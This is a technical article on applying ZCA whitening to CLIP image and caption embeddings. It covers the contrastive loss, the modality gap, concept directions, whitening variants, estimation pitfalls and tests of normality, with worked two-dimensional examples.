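# Whitening CLIP embeddings to find interpretable concept directions

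## What are CLIP embeddings, and what is a concept direction?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a vector of 512 or 768 numbers depending on the version. A photograph and a caption that describes it get similar vectors, so people use CLIP to search for images, sort them into categories and guide image generators with text. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, though. Coordinate 200 of a caption's embedding doesn't measure snow or age, for example, and it tends to rise and fall with other coordinates.

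Whitening is the standard statistical method for removing correlations between coordinates. It is a linear map that also gives every direction the same variance. ZCA whitening is the version that moves the vectors as little as possible. Researchers apply it to CLIP in the hope that human concepts will be easier to find, name and control in the whitened space. Whitening determines the new lengths and angles, but not which axes to interpret.

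### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its image encoder is either a convolutional network or a Transformer that works on patches of the picture. A learned matrix for each encoder projects its output into a shared space, where CLIP rescales every vector to length 1.

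To compare an image vector x with a caption vector y, CLIP uses their cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x·y is the inner product, which you get by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals the inner product.

Training works on batches of n pairs (Radford and colleagues used 32,768 at a time). Every image meets every caption in the batch, which gives n² cosines, of which n belong to true pairs. For image i the loss is

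−log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / ( exp(xᵢ·y₁/τ) + … + exp(xᵢ·yₙ/τ) ) ]

This is a multiple-choice test with n captions as the options. The fraction is the probability the model gives the right caption, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1. The other half of the loss reverses the test, matching each caption to one of the n images, and CLIP averages the two halves.

The temperature τ sets how sharply the test separates captions with similar cosines. CLIP learns it during training, and *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives its final value as 1/100. At that value, a caption whose cosine with the image is only 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight. CLIP can therefore match images to captions using small differences between cosines, and the absolute level of the cosines hardly matters.

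The loss falls when matching image-text pairs move closer together relative to mismatched ones. It depends on the embeddings only through their inner products, which are sums over 512 or 768 coordinates. Rotating all image and text vectors in the same way leaves these inner products, and therefore the loss, unchanged. So the loss does not tie any particular coordinate to a concept such as weather or animals.

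### One vector per caption, or a sequence of them

The text encoder splits a caption into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a marker at each end, and computes a vector for every token, including the markers. Each vector can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so the vector at the end marker can draw on the whole caption. CLIP projects only that vector into the shared space. The result is the pooled text embedding, which CLIP compares with image embeddings.

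Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, takes the non-pooled output of the same encoder, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. This output consists of the vectors at all 77 positions, before the final projection. Each vector has 768 numbers, for a total of 59,136 per prompt. You therefore can't put a direction from the pooled space directly into Stable Diffusion's input, even though the pooled vector in that version of CLIP also has 768 coordinates.

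Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, note that CLIP's training optimises only the end-marker vector, while the image generator conditions on the vectors for the whole prompt, including padding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts by repeating the end marker, which produces dozens of near copies of that vector. When Kim and No blanked out the vectors for the prompt's own words and kept the end marker and padding, the images stayed close to the originals. When they blanked out the end marker and padding instead, the images degraded badly. They mainly tested prompts for which Stable Diffusion reproduces a training image almost exactly, so the effect may be weaker for other prompts.

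*Padding Tone* (2025) compares images made from the end-marker vector alone with images made from the full sequence, using two later versions of the generator. The end-marker images scored 0.30 and 0.31 for their match with the prompt, and the full-sequence images scored 0.34 and 0.33. The end marker therefore seems to hold most of what the generator uses, but CLIP computes the score from its own pooled embeddings, so a prompt detail that never reached the end marker would hardly affect it.

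### Concept directions

A concept direction is a direction in the embedding space that tracks one human concept. One way to find a direction for snow is to embed the captions "a dog", "a house" and "a bus", embed each again with "in snow" added, and subtract each plain caption's embedding from that of its snowy partner. If the three differences point in roughly the same direction, their average is a concept direction for snow. The idea is older than CLIP, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) lists earlier findings of linear structure in word embeddings.

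Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, state the condition exactly. A set of caption embeddings splits into a sum of one vector per ingredient if and only if the difference between two captions never depends on what they have in common. Real embeddings meet this only approximately, so Trager and colleagues average. For captions that combine a colour and an object they write

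u(colour, object) ≈ u₀ + u(colour) + u(object)

where u₀ is the mean of all the captions and u(green) is the mean of the green ones minus u₀. The averaging matters. "A green house" may suggest a greenhouse, and the single caption carries that association with it; in the average over several objects, green is a colour again.

Trager and colleagues tested the additive picture on MIT-States, a collection of photographs with attribute-object labels. They replaced 28,175 caption vectors, one per combination, with sums of 360 averaged vectors, and the share of photographs matched to the right combination rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, the share fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. CLIP does poorly on both tasks even with the original vectors, so these results are only modest support for the additive picture, but the sums clearly keep most of CLIP's accuracy.

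The example uses differences because, as Trager and colleagues note, the origin of the space has no fixed meaning, and the embedding of an empty caption is not at the origin. A concept direction describes a contrast between captions with the concept and captions without it.

Someone looking for a snow direction may want to label one axis as the snow axis. They may instead want a readout direction, a vector w whose inner product w·x scores how much snow is in an embedding x, or a steering direction, a vector v to add to x to get more snow. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a related division from Park and colleagues' work on language models, in which the differences between pairs that vary only in a concept share one subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

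A direction can detect a concept fairly well without isolating it. Suppose that captions with snow usually mention mountains as well. A vector pointing towards both will score most snowy captions highly, so it is a passable way to detect snow in typical captions. But adding it to the embedding of "a bus" will probably add mountains as well as snow, and a person who names the direction from its top-scoring captions could just as well call it "mountains".

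Not every concept has a direction. The survey's evidence comes mostly from language models, several of which represent the days of the week in a circle. Whether a concept has a direction can also depend on how one defines it. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy for black against white pieces and 99% for "mine" against "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, place in the model, definition of the concept and dataset, which seems right for CLIP too.

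### Mean, covariance and principal axes

Describing the shape of a cloud of embeddings takes a few standard quantities. Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, use them for CLIP in their usual form. The mean is the centre of the cloud:

μ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

The covariance matrix Σ is a table with one row and one column per coordinate. The entry for coordinates j and k is

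Σⱼₖ = average of (xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ) over the set

On the diagonal, where j = k, this is the variance of a coordinate, its average squared distance from the mean. Off the diagonal it is positive if two coordinates tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing out the spreads of the two coordinates gives their correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1:

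ρⱼₖ = Σⱼₖ / √(Σⱼⱼ Σₖₖ)

An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning:

Σv = λv

The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the cloud along v. The eigenvectors, in order of decreasing variance, are the principal axes. They are perpendicular to one another, and the data's coordinates along different axes are uncorrelated.

For example, if two coordinates each have variance 4 and their covariance is 3, their correlation is 0.75. The principal axes are then the two diagonals, with variance 7 along the one where the coordinates rise together and variance 1 along the other. The cloud of points is an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees to the original axes and about 2.6 times as long as it is wide.

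### The shape of the raw cloud

In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) describe CLIP's image and caption embeddings as two separate ellipsoid shells in 512 dimensions, each off-centre and tilted. They examined the vectors before CLIP rescales them to length 1, using MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs with captions.

"Shell" means that almost no vectors lie near the centre, which is typical of data in many dimensions. After Levi and Gilboa subtracted the mean, the image vectors had an average length of 7.59, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. "Ellipsoid" means that a minority of coordinates vary far more than the rest.

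The tilt comes from correlations between coordinates. For each coordinate, Levi and Gilboa add up the absolute covariances with all the others and divide by its own variance. This measure overstates correlation because sampling noise adds up over the 511 other coordinates. With 5,000 samples, chance alone would bring the ratio to about 6 even if the coordinates had equal variances and no true correlation. Betser and colleagues provide better evidence by plotting the covariance matrix for the first 20 coordinates, which shows visible correlations.

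The shell's centre is far from the origin, at 0.94 times the shell's typical radius for images and 1.03 times for captions. Liang and colleagues took 5,000 images and 5,000 captions from MS-COCO and found an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions, where unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would average close to zero. The shared offset from the origin accounts for practically all of this similarity. If two image embeddings share an offset of 0.94 radii and otherwise have nothing in common, their cosine should be about 0.94²/(1 + 0.94²), which is 0.47. The same calculation for captions gives 0.51.

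An embedding's position relative to the offset still carries some information. Levi and Gilboa report that embeddings of common scenes and captions lie closer to the direction of the mean, and those of unusual ones lie further from it. Two everyday captions may therefore have a high cosine similarity partly because both are ordinary.

Images and captions also occupy different regions of the space, which Liang and colleagues called the modality gap. With all vectors at length 1, they found that the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart. Levi and Gilboa could tell images from captions on MS-COCO with 100% accuracy using two of the 512 coordinates, 93 and 134. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) notes that the training loss aligns each image with its caption without requiring images and captions as a whole to occupy the same region.

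The formula shows why. If we add one fixed vector g to every caption embedding and ignore the rescaling to length 1, all the captions' scores for a given image x change by the same amount, x·g, which cancels out of the fraction. The change also cancels in the other half of the loss if g is perpendicular to the directions in which image embeddings differ from one another. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that, under certain conditions, training ends with a gap that is perpendicular in this way. One condition is that the two networks' embeddings start out in separate tight clusters, and Liang and colleagues did find a gap in networks with random weights.

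People still disagree about the cause of the modality gap. Levi and Gilboa suggest that separate positions for images and captions let CLIP represent a photograph as ordinary and its caption as unusual. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites experimental evidence against the starting weights as the cause, and concludes that the mechanism is still not understood. Images and captions have different means and covariances, so Betser and colleagues whiten them separately.

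The raw cosine similarity between two caption embeddings therefore reflects both what the captions have in common and an offset that nearly all captions share. It also depends much more on the long axes of the embedding cloud than on the short ones. The cloud is an ellipsoid tilted relative to the raw coordinate axes, which training never tied to concepts, so a change in one coordinate usually comes with changes in many others.

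## What does ZCA whitening compute?

ZCA whitening rescales the tilted ellipsoid of embeddings along its principal axes until the variance is the same in every direction. The name stands for zero-phase component analysis. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applies it to text embeddings before testing them for social bias, in these steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ from every embedding.
2. Estimate the covariance matrix Σ.
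3. Diagonalise it as Σ = VΛVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal axes, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along them.
4. Multiply every centred embedding by W = VΛ^(-1/2)Vᵀ, where Λ^(-1/2) has the numbers 1/√λ on its diagonal.

The whitened embedding is therefore

z = W(x − μ)

The factors of W apply from right to left. Vᵀ expresses the embedding in the principal axes, Λ^(-1/2) divides each of those coordinates by its standard deviation, and V converts the result back to the original axes. W equals Σ^(-1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix.

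Any linear map M changes a covariance matrix Σ into MΣMᵀ. Since VᵀV = I, where I is the identity matrix, the inner factors cancel:

WΣWᵀ = VΛ^(-1/2)Vᵀ · VΛVᵀ · VΛ^(-1/2)Vᵀ = VVᵀ = I

Two coordinates are enough to see it work. Suppose the mean is zero, both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. With semicolons between rows, Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]. Its principal axes are the two diagonals, with variance 1.8 along the one where the coordinates rise together and 0.2 along the other. Whitening multiplies distances along the first by 1/√1.8 = 0.745 and along the second by 1/√0.2 = 2.236. Back in the original axes, this gives

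W = [1.491, −0.745; −0.745, 1.491]

Two captions at (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.88. W maps them to (1.04, 0.15) and (0.15, 1.04), which lowers the similarity to 0.28. The original similarity is high because both captions lie 1.13 from the centre along the long diagonal and only 0.28 to either side of it. Whitening shrinks their shared component along the diagonal to 0.84 and stretches the offsets that separate them to 0.63.

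Whitening can also raise a cosine. The points (1, 0.6) and (−0.6, −1) have opposite coordinates along the long diagonal and the same coordinate along the short one, so whitening raises their cosine from −0.88 to −0.28.

### Centring and standardising do less

Centring moves the cloud to the origin. This can change cosines a great deal when the cloud starts far from the origin, as CLIP's does, but it leaves Σ unchanged. Standardising divides each raw coordinate by its standard deviation, which sets the variances to 1 but keeps the correlations. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) describes whitening as a generalisation of standardising. In the example, the mean is already zero and the variances are already 1, so neither operation changes anything and the cosine stays at 0.88.

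Centring and standardising embeddings without decorrelating them is sometimes the better choice. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) describes a shared space for text, images, video and audio in which the first D coordinates of an embedding also work as a shorter embedding. Full whitening would break this nesting by mixing the coordinates, so the recipe only centres and standardises the text side. In one test of 4,000 audio clips, this raised the rate at which the right match appeared in the top ten from 0.475 to 0.590. With a better input format, the gain was smaller, from 0.593 to 0.626. Because these gains came without removing any correlations, a comparison between raw and whitened embeddings can't show that decorrelation was what helped unless it also includes embeddings that were only centred and standardised.

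### Many matrices whiten the same data

The whitened cloud has variance 1 in every direction, so rotating it changes nothing about its covariance. For any rotation Q,

(QW)Σ(QW)ᵀ = Q(WΣWᵀ)Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I

Conversely, Kessy and colleagues show that every whitening matrix M has the form QΣ^(-1/2), which is equivalent to MᵀM = Σ^(-1).

All these matrices give the same inner products, because

(Mx)·(My) = xᵀMᵀMy = xᵀΣ^(-1)y

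and Q has dropped out. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) draws the practical consequence that a task based on inner products or cosines gives the same results whichever rotation one picks. The coordinates do change with Q, however, which matters as soon as someone wants to give single axes a meaning.

ZCA whitening has Q = I and is the only member of the family whose matrix is symmetric. PCA whitening has Q = Vᵀ, so its matrix is Λ^(-1/2)Vᵀ. It omits ZCA's final rotation, and its first coordinate is the position along the longest principal axis. Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix. It only rescales the first coordinate, then subtracts from each later coordinate the part predictable from the earlier ones. The result depends on the order of the coordinates, which is meaningful for measurements over time but arbitrary for CLIP.

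In the example, the three methods give:

| Whitening | Matrix | (1, 0.6) becomes | (0.6, 1) becomes | Cosine | Mean squared movement of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | [1.491, −0.745; −0.745, 1.491] | (1.04, 0.15) | (0.15, 1.04) | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Cholesky | [1.667, −1.333; 0, 1] | (0.87, 0.60) | (−0.33, 1.00) | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| PCA | [0.527, 0.527; −1.581, 1.581] | (0.84, −0.63) | (0.84, 0.63) | 0.28 | 1.47 |

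(The sign of a principal axis is arbitrary. For PCA whitening the table uses the signs that move the data less.)

The formula is worth checking because papers sometimes use the name ZCA without giving the ZCA formula. *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation* (2024) defines ZCA as Λ^(-1/2)Uᵀ, where U contains the eigenvectors, but this is PCA whitening. Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Plug-and-Play Interpretable Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, label their whitened CLIP text vectors "zca", but the only condition they state is WᵀW = Σ^(-1), which every whitening matrix meets. The choice of whitening matrix matters in their case because they then take a weighted average of the whitened and unwhitened vectors, and that average depends on Q.

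### In what sense ZCA moves the data least

Among all the matrices that whiten a given dataset, ZCA whitening gives the smallest average squared distance between a centred embedding and its whitened version. The proof in Kessy and colleagues is short. Let x be a centred embedding and d the number of coordinates. For the whitening matrix QΣ^(-1/2), expanding the square gives

average of ‖QΣ^(-1/2)x − x‖² = d + tr(Σ) − 2 tr(QΣ^(1/2))

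where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. Writing B = VᵀQV, which is again a rotation, turns it into

tr(QΣ^(1/2)) = √λ₁B₁₁ + … + √λ_d B_dd

No entry of a rotation matrix can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when every diagonal entry of B equals 1. Then B = I and Q = I, which is ZCA. The average movement is (√λ₁ − 1)² + … + (√λ_d − 1)², which in the example is 0.117 + 0.306 ≈ 0.42.

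The result holds for the average over the data, but another method may move a single embedding less. For example, Cholesky whitening moves (1, 0.6) less than ZCA does, but it moves (0.6, 1) much further.

ZCA changes the embeddings less than any other whitening method, but the change is still large. If CLIP embeddings have length 1, their mean squared distance from their centre is at most 1. Whitening in 512 dimensions raises it to 512, so the typical distance from the centre grows by a factor of at least 22.6.

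The distance also depends on the units of the raw coordinates. Kessy and colleagues prefer a variant, ZCA-cor, that standardises the coordinates and then applies ZCA whitening using their correlation matrix. It maximises the average correlation between each new coordinate and its original. ZCA and ZCA-cor give the same result in the example because the variances are already 1.

ZCA keeps whitened data close to the original, which is most useful when the original coordinates have meanings of their own. Kessy and colleagues whiten four measurements of iris flowers. With ZCA, the new coordinates have correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 with the old ones, so they can still be called sepal length, petal width and so on. With PCA whitening, the last two correlations are 0.01 and 0.15. CLIP coordinates have no such names, so ZCA's benefit is smaller there. Whitened and original vectors share coordinate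 axes, so averaging them, as Azam and Akhtar do, at least combines corresponding directions.

### Readout and steering directions cross the map differently

A steering direction v found in the raw space, such as one for snow, becomes Wv after whitening, because adding v to x changes the whitened embedding from W(x − μ) to W(x − μ) + Wv.

A readout direction r has to keep its scores. Since x = W^(-1)z + μ,

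r·x = r·(W^(-1)z) + r·μ = (W^(-T)r)·z + r·μ

where W^(-T) is the inverse transpose of W, the transpose of its inverse. The readout therefore becomes W^(-T)r, and the constant r·μ makes up for the centring. For ZCA whitening W is symmetric, so the inverse transpose is simply W^(-1) = Σ^(1/2).

In the example, W^(-1) = [0.894, 0.447; 0.447, 0.894]. As a readout, the vector (1, 0) gives our two captions scores of 1 and 0.6. After whitening, the readout becomes W^(-1)(1, 0) = (0.894, 0.447), and the scores stay the same. As a steering direction, (1, 0) becomes W(1, 0) = (1.491, −0.745), which is 53 degrees from the whitened readout. Someone who mistakenly multiplied the readout by W would get scores of 1.44 and −0.56, and might conclude that the second caption was about the opposite of snow.

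Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive both rules for general linear maps with a shift. They also prove that the only conversion of readouts into steering directions that is consistent under all invertible linear maps sends every readout to zero. Converting one into the other requires choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. The two rules coincide for rotations, because the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself, but they differ for whitening, which is not a rotation.

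### Whitening only the text changes image-text scores

CLIP scores an image embedding x against a caption embedding y by their dot product, x·y. If whitening replaces each y with Wy, each x must be replaced with W^(-T)x to keep the scores the same. Whitening only the captions changes the similarity measure, giving directions that vary little among captions more weight than they had in training.

Language models offer an example of this compensation. They score each possible next token by the inner product of a context vector and a token vector γ. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) multiplies centred token vectors by Cov(γ)^(-1/2), which is ZCA whitening. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) multiplies differences between context vectors by Cov(γ)^(1/2). When both transformations are applied, the two factors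 cancel, leaving the inner products unchanged.

Centring the CLIP caption embeddings by subtracting their mean μ subtracts the same amount, x·μ, from every caption's score for a given image x, so the ranking of captions for that image stays the same. But x·μ differs between images, so the ranking of images for a caption can change unless one adds x·μ back. CLIP's usual rescaling to length 1 has to happen before the compensated maps, because dividing by the new lengths afterwards would change the scores again.

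Researchers often whiten image and caption embeddings separately instead, as Levi and Gilboa do. Each set then has identity covariance, but the two maps do not compensate for each other, so whitening changes the inner product between an image and a caption. The result also depends on the whitening method, because each set can be rotated independently and stay white. With PCA whitening, for example, the inner product multiplies an image's position on the image axis of greatest variance by a caption's position on the caption axis of greatest variance, and these axes may not correspond. *SCoCCA* (2026) addresses this in CLIP with canonical correlation analysis, which whitens both sets and then picks the rotations that make matching coordinates as correlated as possible.

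Changed similarities can still work better for search. *Isotropy Matters* (Diera, Galke and Scherp, 2024) separately whitened the embeddings of program code and of the comments describing it, then searched for code by cosine similarity. For a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned on matching pairs, separate whitening beat a single shared matrix in all six programming languages, though only by 0.006 to 0.012 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. Without fine-tuning, the results were mixed. *Fusion Embedding* instead trains its audio network to match the standardised text embeddings.

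### Estimating the map from real embeddings

Everything so far assumes that Σ is known. In practice, Σ must be estimated from a sample, and it has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 coordinates and 295,296 for 768.

With fewer samples than dimensions, Σ has eigenvalues of zero and W doesn't exist, as *Low-Rank Updates of Matrix Square Roots* (2022) points out. Software may avoid the error by whitening only the directions in which the sample varies, but this is worse than an error because the output loses the similarities between samples. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) shows that when samples do not outnumber dimensions, whitening without centring makes all of them perpendicular, whatever they contain. With centring, n independent samples have pairwise cosines of −1/(n − 1). If you whitened 500 captions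 in 512 dimensions this way, "a dog" would be exactly as similar to "a puppy" as to "a tax form".

The problem shrinks gradually as the sample grows. With 5,000 samples in 768 dimensions, a common size for CLIP experiments, there are only about 6.5 samples per dimension. If the data were normal with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the estimated eigenvalues would still range from about 0.37 to 1.94, by a standard result on random matrices. Whitening would then stretch the direction with the smallest estimate too much, and new embeddings would have a variance of about 2.7 along it instead of 1.

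Checking the result on the embeddings used to compute W can't reveal this. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (2026) verifies that the covariance matrix after ZCA whitening has values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. The check is useful for catching programming errors, but the formula guarantees this result for the fitting sample. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) give an example of how fitting and testing on the same data distorts results. For 5,000 normal samples in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation of vector lengths should be 0.707, but it is 0.649 after whitening with the sample's own covariance. For their main comparisons, they estimate the map on one half of the data and apply it to the other, which seems the right default.

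Even in large samples, whitening amplifies noise in directions with near-zero eigenvalues. It stretches a direction with variance 0.0001 by a factor of 100. *Robust Differentiable SVD* (2021) notes that computed eigenvalues can be inaccurate even in double precision, and replaces any eigenvalue below a small ε with ε.

A smoother remedy is to add the constant to every eigenvalue:

W_ε = V(Λ + εI)^(-1/2)Vᵀ

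Diera and colleagues call this Soft-ZCA. With ε = 0.2 in our example, the variances after the map are 0.9 and 0.5 instead of 1, and the cosine of the two captions is 0.52, between the raw 0.88 and the fully whitened 0.28. So ε controls the amount of whitening as well as keeping the arithmetic stable. Diera and colleagues got the best search results with ε at 0.1 or 0.01 for the code models without fine-tuning, and at 0.0001 for the fine-tuned CodeBERT.

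These values do not work unchanged for CLIP. For embeddings of length 1 in 512 dimensions, the average eigenvalue is below 0.002, so an ε of 0.01 would be more than five times the average and would prevent most of the whitening. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) solves this by multiplying ε by the average eigenvalue, which makes the setting independent of the data's scale.

Shrinkage is a closely related method. It replaces Σ with a weighted average of Σ and a multiple of the identity matrix:

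(1 − α)Σ + αmI

where m is the average eigenvalue and α lies between 0 and 1. Apart from an overall factor this is Σ plus a constant, αm/(1 − α), on the diagonal, so it gives the same cosines as Soft-ZCA with that ε.

One can also keep only the k largest eigenvalues, which *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) mentions as a way to remove components that may be noise. But this could also remove concept information. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, examined 17 language models and found that in 13 of them, concept directions lay more in the low-variance directions than random directions did. They measured variance over the models' token vectors and took the concept directions from internal activations, so the finding may not apply to CLIP captions. Still, it's a reason to prefer a small ε to a hard cut, at least until someone checks where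 the concepts of interest lie.

A hard cut also makes it impossible to return to the original space exactly. Betser and colleagues describe CLIP whitening as an invertible operation, and for anyone who wants to edit embeddings this is essential, because an image generator trained on raw embeddings can't take whitened ones. The way back from ZCA whitening is

x = VΛ^(1/2)Vᵀz + μ

with Λ + εI in place of Λ if one added a constant. *SEMASIA* (2026) uses the same pattern with Cholesky whitening to translate between the embedding spaces of different models: whiten, apply the translation, then undo the whitening with the saved inverse for the target space. Besides μ and the inverse, it helps to record whether the embeddings had been rescaled to length 1 before whitening, since the two versions have different covariance matrices.

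Steps of equal length in the whitened space can have different lengths when mapped back to the original space. In the example, a step of length 1 along the long diagonal maps to a step of length 1.34, and one along the short diagonal maps to a step of length 0.45.

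## How does whitening change the shape of the CLIP embedding cloud?

Researchers have measured how the lengths and angles of real caption embeddings vary after whitening, and whether the embeddings form clusters, because equal variance in every direction doesn't determine these properties.

Most of these papers used PCA whitening, which differs from ZCA whitening only by a rotation, so their results on lengths and angles also hold for ZCA. Only results about single coordinates, such as the share that look normally distributed, depend on which of the two is used.

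### Angles become less crowded

Betser and colleagues embedded the 5,000 images of the MS-COCO validation set and their captions with CLIP ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have 768 coordinates. They whitened the image and caption embeddings separately. The cosine similarities between pairs of images vary widely around 0.5 before whitening and lie close to zero afterwards.

Centring alone is enough to bring the average cosine down to about zero. But the centred cosines still vary more than the whitened ones, because a few long axes dominate them. For two unrelated centred embeddings, the typical size of the cosine is roughly

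√(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal axes. If 100 of the 768 directions shared all the variance equally, this would be 1/√100 = 0.1. It is smallest when all 768 variances are equal, as they are after whitening, and then it is 1/√768 = 0.036.

Whitening is meant to make small differences between captions easier to see by giving the short axes of the cloud the same weight as the long ones. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* points out that the long axes can mask real differences along the short ones in the raw cosine. For example, suppose "a dog in snow" and "a dog on a beach" agree along the long axes, because those mostly separate animals from food and vehicles. The captions will have a high raw cosine even if they differ clearly along several short axes.

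Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, write the whitened cosine in terms of the raw embeddings x and y:

(x − μ)ᵀΣ^(-1)(y − μ) / √[ (x − μ)ᵀΣ^(-1)(x − μ) · (y − μ)ᵀΣ^(-1)(y − μ) ]

This is the cosine version of the Mahalanobis distance, a common statistical measure of distance in standard deviations. Two standard deviations from the mean count the same along a short axis as along a long one.

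More even angles don't always make embeddings more useful. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that whitening spread the embeddings of LLaMA 2, a language model, almost perfectly evenly by a standard measure. Whitening improved the embeddings of BERT and LLaMA but worsened those of ChatGPT, and the paper concludes that it doesn't seem to work for fine-tuned models. This is some reason for caution with CLIP, whose training also tunes its embeddings for comparison by cosine. However, the fine-tuned CodeBERT in the previous section gained slightly from whitening.

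### Coordinates that look normal in a cloud that isn't

Betser and colleagues also argue that whitened embeddings approximately follow a standard normal distribution. To check, they split the 5,000 embeddings into 20 groups of 250 and ran two tests on each coordinate. The Anderson–Darling test compares the values with a normal curve, giving extra weight to the tails. Averaged over the groups, 98.3% of image coordinates and 90.1% of caption coordinates passed. On the D'Agostino–Pearson test, which detects asymmetry and unusual tails, more than 99% of both image and caption coordinates passed.

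A normal distribution would be very convenient. If the coordinates of a whitened embedding z were independent and standard normal, its log-likelihood would be

log p(z) = −½ (d log 2π + ‖z‖²)

One could then read off how probable a caption is from the length of its whitened embedding, without training anything.

In September 2026, Ahnouch and Elaachak repeated the measurement with the same version of CLIP and got nearly the same pass rates. They then varied the group size:

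| Embeddings per group | Image coordinates that pass | Caption coordinates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 98.7% | 92.3% |
| 500 | 90.8% | 57.3% |
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 31.0% |
| 2,500 | 40.2% | 10.8% |
| 5,000 | 26.4% | 2.6% |

With all 5,000 embeddings in one group, 96.4% of coordinates still pass if the data are truly normal. The high pass rates at 250 therefore mostly reflect how little a test can detect in 250 values. Ahnouch and Elaachak estimate that an average coordinate starts to fail at a group size of about

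n ≈ 216/γ²

where γ is its excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are that is zero for a normal distribution. The image coordinates averaged 0.44 and the caption coordinates 0.66, which gives group sizes of about 1,100 and 500.

The original scores already suggested that the data weren't exactly normal. Betser and colleagues reported average Anderson–Darling scores of 0.489 for images and 0.593 for captions. Both are below the pass mark of 0.752, but simulations of the whole procedure with normal data averaged 0.389. The simulated averages varied by only about 0.002 from run to run, so the gap can't be chance.

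These departures are fairly small, and for many purposes one could still treat a single coordinate as normal. The joint distribution of the coordinates is a bigger problem. Betser and colleagues reason that uncorrelated normal coordinates are independent, but this is only true if the coordinates are jointly normal. For example, suppose a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and a fair coin toss decides whether b equals a or −a. Both a and b are normal, and their correlation is zero. But they always have the same absolute value, so they are strongly dependent, and tests on single coordinates can't detect this.

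Vector lengths can reveal this kind of dependence. In 768 dimensions, normally distributed vectors almost all have a length close to 27.7. For a normal sample whitened with its own covariance matrix, the standard deviation of the lengths is 0.65 (see the previous section). Ahnouch and Elaachak measured standard deviations of 3.92 for images and 5.18 for captions, about 6 and 8 times as large.

Levi and Gilboa had noticed the same thing in 2024 with ViT-B/32, the 512-dimensional version of CLIP. They found standard deviations of 4.04 for images and 4.64 for captions, and called the normal distribution a crude approximation. They said these standard deviations were 8 to 9 times that of normal data, which they took to be 0.5. The correct value is 0.707, so the factor is about 6.

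The later paper reports good agreement between the measured standard deviation of image lengths, 3.94, and a theoretical value of 3.96. Ahnouch and Elaachak traced the theoretical value to the formula √(d − m²), where d is the number of dimensions and m is the measured average length, 27.43. Whitening a sample with its own covariance matrix forces the average squared length to equal d, so the formula gives the measured standard deviation for any distribution. For captions, the reported average length of 28.49 makes d − m² negative, and the published 6.60 comes from dropping the sign.

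That caption average is odd because it implies an average squared length of 844 instead of 768. Betser and colleagues report that some caption coordinates were so strongly correlated that the whitening matrix became unstable, so they replaced one coordinate of each such pair with random noise. This might partly explain the discrepancy. Ahnouch and Elaachak got an average caption length of 27.07.

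The whitened cloud isn't round either. In a round cloud, an embedding's length would not depend on its direction, but Ahnouch and Elaachak found that CLIP embeddings tend to be shorter when they line up with the leading principal axis. The correlation between length and alignment is −0.45 for images and −0.27 for captions, and close to zero for artificial, normally distributed data with the same covariance matrix.

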